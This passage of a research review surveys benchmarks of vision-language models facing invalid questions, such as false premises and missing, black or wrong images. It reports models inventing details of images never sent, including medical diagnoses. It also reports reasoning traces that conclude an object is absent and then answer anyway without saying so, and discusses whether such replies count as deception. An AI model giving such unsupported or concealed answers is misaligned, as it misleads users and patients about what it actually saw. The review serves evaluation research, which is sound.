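| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | "There is no television" | It accepts a false premise | 72.76% | 71.9% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | "There is no magazine" | Either of the last two, or both together | 43.51% | 45.2% |

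The study describes the published figures as averages for ten models, but they match the mean of all 15 rows in its results, five of which repeat a model with step-by-step reasoning turned on. The last column leaves out those five rows.

The most informative comparisons are with the last question. The television and magazine questions use the same templates, so the drop of about 27 points between them comes from the magazine's resemblance to something in the picture. The two magazine questions name the same object, but only the last one presupposes that it is there, which lowers the score by about 31 points. The gap between the newspaper and magazine questions in the first two rows is harder to interpret because the right answer also changes from "yes" to "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" would widen it. Asking whether the television is in the image would have separated that tendency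 from the effect of resemblance.

If spotting a lookalike and resisting a false premise were independent abilities, a model's score on the last question should be roughly the product of its scores on the two before it. This holds for the two strongest models. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 74.8%, against a product of 74.9%, and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored 68.6%, against 68.5%. The other eight models scored 7 to 20 points below the product, so the combined question was harder for them than it would be if the two abilities were independent. The smallest model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, correctly denied that the lookalike was present in 62.8% of photographs but rejected only 1.9% of the questions about where it was.

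### How much of the failure is real

The labels look sound, since a human check found that 113 of 114 lookalike objects were absent. The scores for the last question depend more on how the judge treats replies that correct the premise and then answer a nearby question. Seed-2.0-Lite often replied this way, correcting the premise and then giving a position for the real object. It scored 68.6% with the original judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, but 54.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Most other models' scores changed much less between the two judges. The coding scheme described earlier counts such replies as abstention, which supports the higher figure.

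Some of the remaining errors may also be harmless. If someone calls a newspaper a magazine and asks which half of the picture it is in, "the lower half" is a useful answer. In three of the eight question templates, the asker could have misnamed the object in this way. The other five mention both objects, as in "Is the magazine to the left or to the right of the newspaper?", so the asker can't mean the newspaper by "magazine". Scoring the two groups separately would show how many of the errors are serious.

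The benchmark also has no valid location questions, so it can't detect a model that refuses all of them. A program that always replied that the object was absent would fail every newspaper question and pass the rest. Its overall score would be 75%, above the ten models' average of 72.6%.

### False premises and human memory

Wang and colleagues took the idea from experiments on human memory. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975), 490 people in four experiments watched films of events such as car accidents and then answered questions about them. In one experiment, some viewers were asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the film showed no barn. Others were asked the same question with no mention of a barn. A week later, more than 17% of those who had heard about the barn said they had seen one. In another experiment, a question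 about children getting on a school bus made viewers more likely to remember a bus that was not in the film.

These results show that people also absorb false premises, but they don't give a human score on PVFH-Bench. Loftus measured what people remembered a week after a short film, whereas the models could use the photograph when they answered. Someone who could rewatch the film would presumably notice that there was no barn. A closer comparison is the household robot study described earlier, in which people declined invalid questions about twice as often as the best model.

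### Refusals by kind of question

PVFH-Bench covers only one kind of invalid question. An earlier dataset, HaloQuest (2024), combined false premises with visually difficult images, some of them AI-generated, and used a model to judge free-form answers. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that uses images from HaloQuest and COCO. Its 12,158 questions about 2,334 images are all meant to be unanswerable.

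| Kind | Questions | Example | How often models refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context dependent | 3,122 | Why the elephants are gathering by the water | Among the most often |
| False premise | 2,623 | A question about a blizzard in a scene without snow | Among the most often |
| Vague description | 2,430 | A question about "the thing" | Less often |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings | Least often, typically below 5% |

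The 28 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, refused 21.3% of the questions on average. Rates ranged from 7.4% for Alibaba's QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Meta's Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. The charts behind the breakdown by kind show how each model's refusals were divided among the four kinds, so the 5% may be a share of refusals rather than of subjective questions.

The average of 21.3% probably understates how often these models would refuse ordinary unanswerable questions. Zhu and colleagues first gave the candidate questions to five strong models and kept only the questions that at least three of the models tried to answer. This filtering makes the test harder, especially for those five models, which were among the 28 tested.

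Not every answer is a mistake, however. A third of the questions are subjective, and giving an opinion on whether a scene evokes a feeling is not dishonest. The low refusal rate for these questions may therefore show that models respond as most people would. The refusal rates for questions with false premises or missing context are better evidence that models answer by default.

On MoHoBench, Llama-3.2-90B refused most often but scored lowest on the quality of its reasons and the helpfulness of its replies. The benchmark contains only unanswerable questions, so it can't show whether the model would also refuse answerable ones.

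Zhu and colleagues also tested five of the models on 1,000 of the questions after degrading the images. Adding random noise generally made the models refuse less often, even though it left them less evidence. The researchers suggest that the models could still recognize parts of the picture and treated this as understanding.

### Hidden objects and misleading views

Noise affects the whole picture, but in ordinary scenes the missing evidence is often hidden behind an object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, studied this with SpatialUncertain, a benchmark of computer-generated rooms. They could place a cabinet in front of a chair, for instance, and measure exactly how much of the chair remained visible. If less than 5% did, the correct answer to questions about its position, distance or size was "Cannot determine", although "Is the chair visible?" remained a valid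 question.

A separate set of questions used images taken after moving the camera towards one of two similar objects, which made its apparent size misleading. The smaller of two paintings might look larger, or two identical chairs might look different in size. Models had to compare the objects' real sizes. The table gives results, in percent, for five of the eight models and the average for all eight.

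| Model | Objects visible enough: correct | Object hidden: "Cannot determine" | Misleading view: correct | Misleading view: abstained | Misleading view: followed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7 | 63.6 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2 | 8.4 | 26.6 | 8.9 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 21.1 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 4.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 | 22.6 | 6.2 | 68.4 |
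| Average of eight | 56.9 | 36.2 | 21.0 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

When the objects were hidden, random guessing would pick the correct answer, "Cannot determine", 23.3% of the time. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 picked it less often than that. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, picked it most often but was also the least accurate when the objects were visible, which suggests that it was more cautious in general.

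Questions about misleading views are less clearly unanswerable than questions about hidden objects. When Zhang and colleagues first released the study in May 2026, they treated abstention as the right reply to both and reported average accuracies of around 30% for hidden objects and below 10% for misleading views. The revised version drops those averages and counts abstention on misleading views separately, as neither right nor wrong. This is fairer because a single photograph sometimes contains enough geometric information to work out real sizes, for example when two paintings hang on the same wall. The figure below 10% was partly a result of treating abstention as the only correct answer, which is disputable. The more serious problem is that the models followed the misleading appearance 59.1% of the time.

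The same thing happened with real photographs. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini 35 pairs of objects from different viewpoints. For 30 pairs, it gave contradictory answers about which object was larger, each time naming the one that took up more of the picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 23 pairs. This is strong evidence even without an answer key, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong.

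When asked which of five views would best settle a question about sizes, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time. In a second task, it could either answer from the misleading view or indicate that it couldn't tell and then choose a better one. It succeeded only 28.5% of the time, even though a correct answer from the first view also counted. It could often identify a better view when asked to, but it seldom indicated that it needed one. The scores for the second task should be treated with some caution because two of the open models scored lower on it than their share of correct first answers, which should be impossible under the scoring rules.

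### Videos that stop too soon

*TRAPSBench* (August 2026) uses 1,404 matched pairs to test how models handle missing evidence in videos of simulated physics. One video in a pair might show dice tumble and come to rest, while the other stops before they settle. In other pairs, a wall hides the outcome. Because a simulator generates the scenes, the correct outcome is known exactly and the videos have no editing marks. In half of the pairs, the video stays the same and only the question changes, for example to ask about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

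The benchmark scores models with the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS):

PECS = accuracy on valid items × max(0, invalid items declined − valid items declined)

All three quantities are rates between 0 and 1. Of the invented systems in the scoring section, A (always answers), B (always declines) and C (declines at random) all score 0, and D scores 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.42. A perfect system scores 1. Unlike plain accuracy, PECS does not depend on the mix of valid and invalid questions. But it penalizes a false abstention twice, because refusing a valid question lowers both the accuracy and the difference in brackets.

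PECS can't detect when a system relies on wording. The text-only system E would score 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24, even though it receives no images. Wording can't help in the pairs where only the video changes, so those pairs test vision better.

| Model | Valid: correct | Invalid: declined | Valid: declined | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.246 |
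| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.199 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.126 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.018 |

Without any instruction to abstain, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest PECS of the 16 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was newer and more accurate but declined to answer less often. It overtook Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt told the models to admit insufficient evidence, so its low score without that instruction reflects its default behavior more than an inability to recognize when evidence is insufficient.

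Models declined invalid questions more often than questions whose videos lacked the evidence to answer them. In an earlier run with unpredictable scenes, such as falling dice, GPT-5 Pro declined 23.8% of the invalid questions about complete videos but only 0.4% of the questions about videos that stopped too soon. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6% and 6.5%, respectively. Some of this gap comes from the questions themselves, since *TRAPSBench* acknowledges that the invalid ones can be recognized from the text alone. When a wall hid the outcome, the invalid questions asked about unobservable details instead, and GPT-5 Pro's rates were much closer, at 28.6% and 23.7%.

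In a sample of about 100 wrong answers from each of six models, 87% to 99% included invented observations, as if the model had been shown the rest of the video.

There is little sign that newer models have solved the problem, though they may do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small model released after every Gemini model in these two studies, answered most of VAD-R's invalid questions when nothing in the prompt suggested declining.

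### Documents with nearly the right answer

A long document makes default answering more likely because it usually contains something close to what the question asks for. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) changes valid questions by replacing a detail with another of the same type from the same document, such as 2011 with 2009, so the new question still sounds plausible.

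A swap can accidentally produce a valid question, so Gemini 2.5 Flash checked every page for an answer. Of 2,176 candidates, 593 passed this check. People reviewed 30% of the questions the model had marked unanswerable and agreed with about 97% of those judgements.

The 12 models received one to three pages at a time, and the correct reply was "No answer". The page score is the share of correct replies to each question, averaged over all questions. The document score is the share of questions that a model got right every time. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a page score of 66.3% and a document score of 23.9% on one of the two document collections, and 73.8% and 16.3% on the other. The best document scores for any model on the two collections were 59.9% and 58.1%.

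The document score is strict because a single mistake fails the whole document. A model that is right on 74% of pages would get through a five-page document without an error only 22% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The document score is also the more realistic measure, since correct refusals on other pages don't make up for giving a user one invented figure. Models had particular trouble when the swapped detail came from the page they were shown, and they did worse with details from tables than with those from headers and footnotes.

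As in MoHoBench, every question is invalid, so a program that always replied "No answer" would get full marks. The scores show how often the questions misled models, but not how well models could tell the altered questions from the originals.

Systems that search for documents before answering face a similar problem. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,775 items and found that they usually failed to decline to answer when the retrieved material was noisy or misleading.

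### Whether reasoning helps

Many current models can reason step by step before they reply, which might help by giving them a chance to check whether the object is there. Wang and colleagues compared five PVFH-Bench models with and without reasoning: Qwen3.5-Plus, Seed-2.0-Lite, Seed-2.0-Mini and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table gives the averages across the five models, again using the newspaper photograph as the example.

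| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is the television? | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Where is the magazine? | 60.93% | 40.16% |

Reasoning helped slightly when the question was whether the lookalike was present, but it did a lot of harm when the question assumed it was. All five models got worse at the second kind of question, and Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 74.8% to 36.8%.

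Wang and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning builds on the false premise. The model looks for the magazine, finds the newspaper, and treats it as evidence for the magazine. More than two thirds of the errors on the last question were on photographs where the same model had correctly answered that the lookalike was absent. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. In its reasoning, the model correctly concluded that there was no licence plate, continued "But I have to answer the question", and used another sign in place of the plate. Its final answer was "to the right", with no mention that the plate was missing.

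The reasoning versions of the two Qwen3-VL models are separate models with different training, so comparing them with the non-reasoning versions does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The other three models were each run with reasoning on and off, and all three did worse with it on, so the difference in training can't explain the whole effect.

Research on text has found the same pattern. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much of a medicine prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers compared two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average.

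The reasoning models did worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning normally helps. Kirichenko and colleagues made some questions in these subjects unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented what was missing. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to valid questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Like Qwen3.5-Plus with the licence plate, the models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recognize unsolvable problems without saying so.

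Reasoning sometimes improves abstention. In TRAPSBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of the invalid items with reasoning and 34% without it, and its PECS rose from 0.199 to 0.292. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined fewer than the ordinary version, 29% compared with 38%. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning made almost no difference. AbstentionBench also found mixed results when it varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

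The effect of reasoning may depend on what the model reasons about. In PVFH-Bench, reasoning helped a little when the question was whether an object existed and hurt when the question was where it was. The MM-AQA results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this explanation, since a general request to reason made little difference but an instruction to list the missing evidence made a large one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, improved without such an instruction, so the way a model learned to reason probably matters too. Testers should therefore report results with and without reasoning for each model, because the setting with the best accuracy on valid questions may not be the best at declining invalid ones.

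## How models respond when the image is missing, blank or wrong

People can dispute whether most invalid questions are really unanswerable. A horse may be hidden behind a fence, or an expert may be able to read a blurred number. When the image is missing, nobody can answer a question about its content, such as what a licence plate says, so the tester doesn't need annotators to confirm that the question is invalid.

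Missing images are also a realistic problem. Uploads fail, and software that passes messages between AI systems can drop an attachment.

### Descriptions of images that were never sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested how models respond to missing images using Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to circuit diagrams and satellite views. They sent each question as text, with no image and no indication that one was missing. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or showed uncertainty. Replies that did neither counted as mirages, the study's term for confident descriptions of images that do not exist.

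The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction typical of such tests, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each listing the features that supposedly identified it.

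The earlier comparison of judges showed that a judge that sees only the reply can be unreliable, but it made most of its mistakes on wrong images. Ahmed and colleagues found that a judge with the same instructions agreed well with people on black images (Cohen's kappa = 0.84). Phantom-0 contains no wrong images, so its rates are probably sound. They may be slightly low, because a reply such as "It's hard to be sure, but it looks like a hawk" would not count as a mirage.

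The medical replies are the most worrying. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without attaching any image. "Normal" was among the most common results, but overall the model diagnosed disease more often, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt encouraged this by stating that one image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis, but a patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload might send something very similar.

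The same models noticed missing images more often in consumer chat applications than through developer interfaces. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed most of that advantage. Software that records an attachment and then loses it could produce such a message.

### Correct answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six established benchmarks without their images. They summarized the results with a mirage score:

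mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The average was 70% to 80% for each model, and individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones highest.

When a model answers a benchmark question correctly without the image, the benchmark is flawed, because the model could get the answer from the question, the options or earlier exposure to the data. The Phantom-0 finding is a different problem, in which models describe an absent image because they fail to detect that it is absent. The benchmark results cannot show whether the models detected the missing image, since most of the prompts told the model that it "MUST select exactly one answer".

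Ahmed and colleagues measured both on the same questions, using a neutral prompt that left models free to decline. The table gives averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five of the ten question sources. The accuracy figures exclude empty replies, most of which came from GPT-5.5.

| Questions about | Answered without image | Declined | Empty reply | Accuracy without image | Accuracy with image |
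|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 39% | 43% | 19% | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs | 33% | 49% | 18% | 9% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 75% | 13% | 12% | 61% | 74% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 86% | 0% | 14% | 57% | 60% |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 41% | 43% |

Models detected the missing image most often on questions about documents and photographs, where having the image also improved accuracy most. But almost none of those questions are multiple-choice, while all the questions from the other three sources are. Among questions of the same format, how readily models answered without the image was barely related to how much the image helped. A list of options probably makes a model more likely to answer, whether or not it can work out which option is right. Accuracy with images may be low for some sources because the test cut off long replies.

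The mirage score also has a weakness, because lucky guesses inflate it. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them gets a mirage score of 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, even though the questions contain no clues to the answers. The counts that Asadi and colleagues published for three multiple-choice benchmarks can be used to check how much this matters. In the next table, the accuracies without images and the mirage scores come from those counts. The last column is explained below.

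| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
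| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |

Random guessing would score 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, whose questions each have five options. Subtracting that 20% from both accuracies before dividing lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score from 67% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 49% to 31%. The corrected scores still indicate substantial leakage, but less than the original ones did.

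The counts also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added. For that to be true, every mirage score must be above 50%, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's are not. The counts may come from a separate run.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark in the first table, has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. Asadi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On a private test set, it outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

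The result seriously undermines the benchmark, but it does not show that the model knows more about X-rays than radiologists do. The model was trained on 100,000 examples of the benchmark's questions and answers, which the radiologists had not studied. Keeping the test set private did not help, presumably because its questions follow the same patterns as the public ones. The TDIUC text-only baseline succeeded on absurd questions in much the same way in 2017.

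Testers often look for such leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this can underestimate the problem. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table above when they gave it these instructions than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five.

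They suggest that the model works in two different ways and picks up on hidden patterns only when it behaves as if an image were present. That is possible, but the evidence comes from one model and one wording, and the warning also asked for a written reason. A text-only baseline should include a run with the ordinary prompt, because the benchmark will use that prompt.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

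Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing models on existing benchmarks:

1. Run every model on the benchmark without the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training data, and remove what it gets right too.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

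Without the optional third step, the filter removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro. Accuracy then fell in eight of nine cases (last column of the table), and the second- and third-ranked models swapped places on two of the three benchmarks.

Much of this removal could be luck. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions, and with four options the figure is 58%. B-Clean would discard all of those questions even if every one needed its image. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from random guessing. Their models sometimes declined or returned nothing, so they had fewer chances to be right. The rule also flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, excluding yes/no ones. This figure is more informative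 because a random guess at such a question is hardly ever correct.

The filter also keeps only the questions that the models guessed wrong from the wording, so a model that relies on the wording even when it has the image will do especially badly. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The remaining questions are probably harder as well. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering. Running each model several times with the options in a different order, and removing only the questions it consistently gets right, would discard fewer good ones.

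### Charts with the images removed

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, after removing all the charts. OpenAI classified 87% of the replies from its earlier reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI changed the training between the two models, giving gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some of these tasks were user requests with important content removed. OpenAI's example is a question about an image that isn't available, so the test was very close to the training. On AbstentionBench, the broader set of unanswerable text questions, correct abstentions rose only from 44% to 53% of cases.

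The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later for GPT-5.2, split the chart questions by how strictly the prompt controlled the format of the reply:

| Model | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes the increase partly to GPT-5.2 prioritizing format instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow it to report that the chart is missing. Strict formatting can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient requirements, and the same strict prompts had no ill effect on GPT-5.1. The 9% for gpt-5-thinking may not be comparable with these figures, because the later test counted any attempt to answer.

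Ahmed and colleagues found a similar effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with black and wrong images. Telling the model to answer directly, without explanation, raised its rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 89.9%. When replies must follow a fixed format, including a value for "no image" or "cannot tell" can reduce the problem. Testing both kinds of prompt is useful because a good result with free-form replies may not hold when the reply must be a number.

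Two later OpenAI reports do not show whether the increase in GPT-5.2 persisted. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include missing images. OpenAI instead estimated deception by having the new model rewrite the last reply in a sample of real conversations. The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists no deception test.

### Whether "deception" is the right word

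OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Some replies about missing images fit this definition. If a model concludes in its reasoning that there is no chart but describes one in its reply, the reply conceals that conclusion. The Qwen model did something similar when it gave the licence plate's position without mentioning its conclusion that there was no plate.

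Other replies are harder to call deceptive. In the examples from Asadi and colleagues, the reasoning often describes the absent image as confidently as the reply does, so the fault looks more like a mistake than a deception. "Based on the image provided" arguably still misrepresents what the model did, since it never examined an image, but counting that as deception would make nearly every mirage deceptive, whether or not the model had registered that the image was missing. It is also hard to call "7" deceptive when the prompt allowed only an integer.

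"Unsupported answer" is a better label for the overall rate because it describes the reply without implying why the model gave it. A tester who can read the model's reasoning could report separately how often it noted the missing image and answered anyway. That figure would be approximate, since written reasoning may omit things that influenced the reply. The harm to the user is the same whether or not the model noted that the image was missing.

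Figures labelled "deception" can measure different things. OpenAI reported that deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, while the missing-chart rates rose sharply. Both results can be true, because ordinary use includes many other kinds of deception and presumably few missing images.

### Black images and wrong images

A missing image is only one way for the evidence to fail. The camera may produce a black frame, or a clinic's software may attach another patient's scan. Ahmed and colleagues cover these cases by asking each question four times:

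- with the correct image
- with an all-black image
- with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray
- with a wrong image from a different domain, such as a scanned invoice

Every version of a question has the same wording, so a model cannot tell from the wording which version is invalid. The version with the correct image is a valid question for comparison. The main test has 1,000 questions from ten sources.

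Ahmed and colleagues ran it on ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters before training them to decline. According to the judge that reads a caption of the image, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and 88.2% (Idefics3-8B) of the invalid items. The earlier comparison with human labels suggests these figures are somewhat too high.

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a black image and a question about population growth between 1999 and 2013. It replied that the image showed 45 million for 1999 and 60 million for 2013. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL at three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B). For the two larger sizes, the different-domain figures are calculated from the other columns.

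| Qwen2.5-VL | Black image | Wrong, same domain | Wrong, different domain | All invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% | 37.5% | 23.7% | 45.0% |
| 32B | 49.0% | 39.2% | 27.6% | 38.6% |
| 72B | 36.5% | 30.2% | 17.6% | 28.1% |

The models did worst on black images, which should be the easiest to recognize. The scoring explains part of this, because a reply to a wrong image also passes if it describes what that image shows, and a black image offers nothing to describe. But in an earlier run with 390 questions, the 7B model also acknowledged the problem least often for black images, in 35% of replies, compared with 49% for wrong images from the same domain and 66% for those from a different one. Since a black image is so easy to detect, the cause is almost certainly default answering rather than a failure of vision.

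Question format also seems to matter. On the five sources made up almost entirely of multiple-choice questions, the 7B model gave unsupported answers to 55–85% of the invalid items. On the other five, the range was 19–29%. The sources also differ in subject, so question format may not account for the whole gap.

The instruction to rely on visual evidence raised the rates in Phantom-0, but in a pilot with 100 of these questions it lowered the 7B model's rate from 45.7% to 34.0%. Perhaps the instruction helps when there is an image to check, even a useless one, and hurts when there is none. The two studies also used very different models.

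Wrong images from the same domain are harder to reject than those from a different domain, and for models trained to decline, they are the hardest of the three invalid versions. A model can reject a black image without using the question, and it can reject an invoice because the question is about lungs. To reject another patient's X-ray, it has to look for the particular thing the question mentions. Ahmed and colleagues trained a separate detector to judge whether an image fits a question. It wrongly accepted none of the black images, 18.6% of the wrong images from a different domain and 54.4% of those from the same domain.

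The study's two labellers also found replies about wrong images difficult to judge, although the domain made less difference to them than to the models. They disagreed almost as often about replies to different-domain images (40 of 140) as about replies to same-domain ones, and much less often about replies to black images. Most disagreements were about whether a reply simply described the image shown or treated it as the one the question was about. Because the labellers were judging replies, their disagreements do not measure how well people detect a wrong image themselves.

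Some same-domain items may be valid. "Is there fluid around the lungs?" can be answered from almost any chest X-ray, so a model that answers it correctly for the X-ray it received has made no mistake. Ahmed and colleagues checked 3,000 same-domain pairs from their training data and found only two in which the wrong image plausibly supported the question. But they compared the wording of questions and answers and looked for duplicate images, which would not reveal a general question that suits both X-rays. A fairer test would use only questions that mention something specific to the correct image. No model can detect a misfiled scan from a general question, so the software has to check that the scan belongs to the patient.

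## Why models answer anyway, and what training them to decline achieves

A model asked about the color of the horse in a photograph of a black cow might reply that the horse is brown. It may have mistaken the cow for a horse. It may have had no training in how to reply when the object is missing. Or its internal calculations may register that there is no horse without this affecting the reply. All three can be true of the same model, but they call for different remedies: better vision, different training examples, or a stronger link between the internal signal and the reply.

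### Misreading the image

Misreading the picture is part of the problem when the absent object resembles something in it, like the magazine and newspaper in PVFH-Bench. It also seems to explain why some models fail to detect that a photograph shows too little to answer the question. When He and Chen asked the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether a viewer could answer each question in VAD-R, it correctly answered "no" for all 45 invalid questions about text and position, but for only 27 of the 63 about counting. It was free to answer "no", so it probably could not detect that the objects were uncountable. The much larger Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" for 62 of the 63 invalid counting questions and still answered "yes" for 56 of the 63 valid ones.

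Misreading cannot explain unsupported answers about black images. After Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline, the rate of such answers fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, averaged over four training runs. The rate after training was 3.5% for wrong images from a different domain and 24.4% for wrong images from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray. Misreading may therefore explain many of the errors that remain after training, but not most of the original ones. Even for the remaining errors the evidence is mixed, because the link between errors and the wrong image's similarity to the correct one weakened within a single domain.

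### Training that never covers invalid input

Ahmed and colleagues argue that standard training gives a model little reason to use the image when the answer is easy to guess, and no reason at all to decline. Training lowers a model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. A model that uses the image can bring its loss down to *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing both. A model that ignores the image can get no lower than *H*(*A*|*Q*), the uncertainty that remains after seeing only the question. The cost of ignoring the image is therefore:

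*H*(*A*|*Q*) − *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*) = *I*(*A*;*V*|*Q*)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds to what the question already suggests about the answer.

For example, suppose the training data pair the question "What colour is the horse?" with 100 clear photographs, of which 98 show a brown horse and 2 a white one. A model that uses the photographs can reach a loss of 0. A model that ignores them does best by giving "brown" a probability of 98% and "white" 2%, for a loss of 0.98 × 0.020 + 0.02 × 3.912, or about 0.10. If half the horses were white, its lowest possible loss would be 0.69, about seven times as high.

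None of the 100 photographs is black or lacks a horse. A model that would answer "brown" to a black image and one that would say the image is black therefore have exactly the same training loss. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model fills this gap by averaging over the images it would expect with the question:

*p*(answer | question, no image) = sum over possible images of *p*(answer | question, image) × *p*(image | question)

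In the example, the model would answer "brown" with a probability of 98%. The same reasoning could explain why models describe alarming diseases in medical images that nobody sent, since many images in medical collections show disease.

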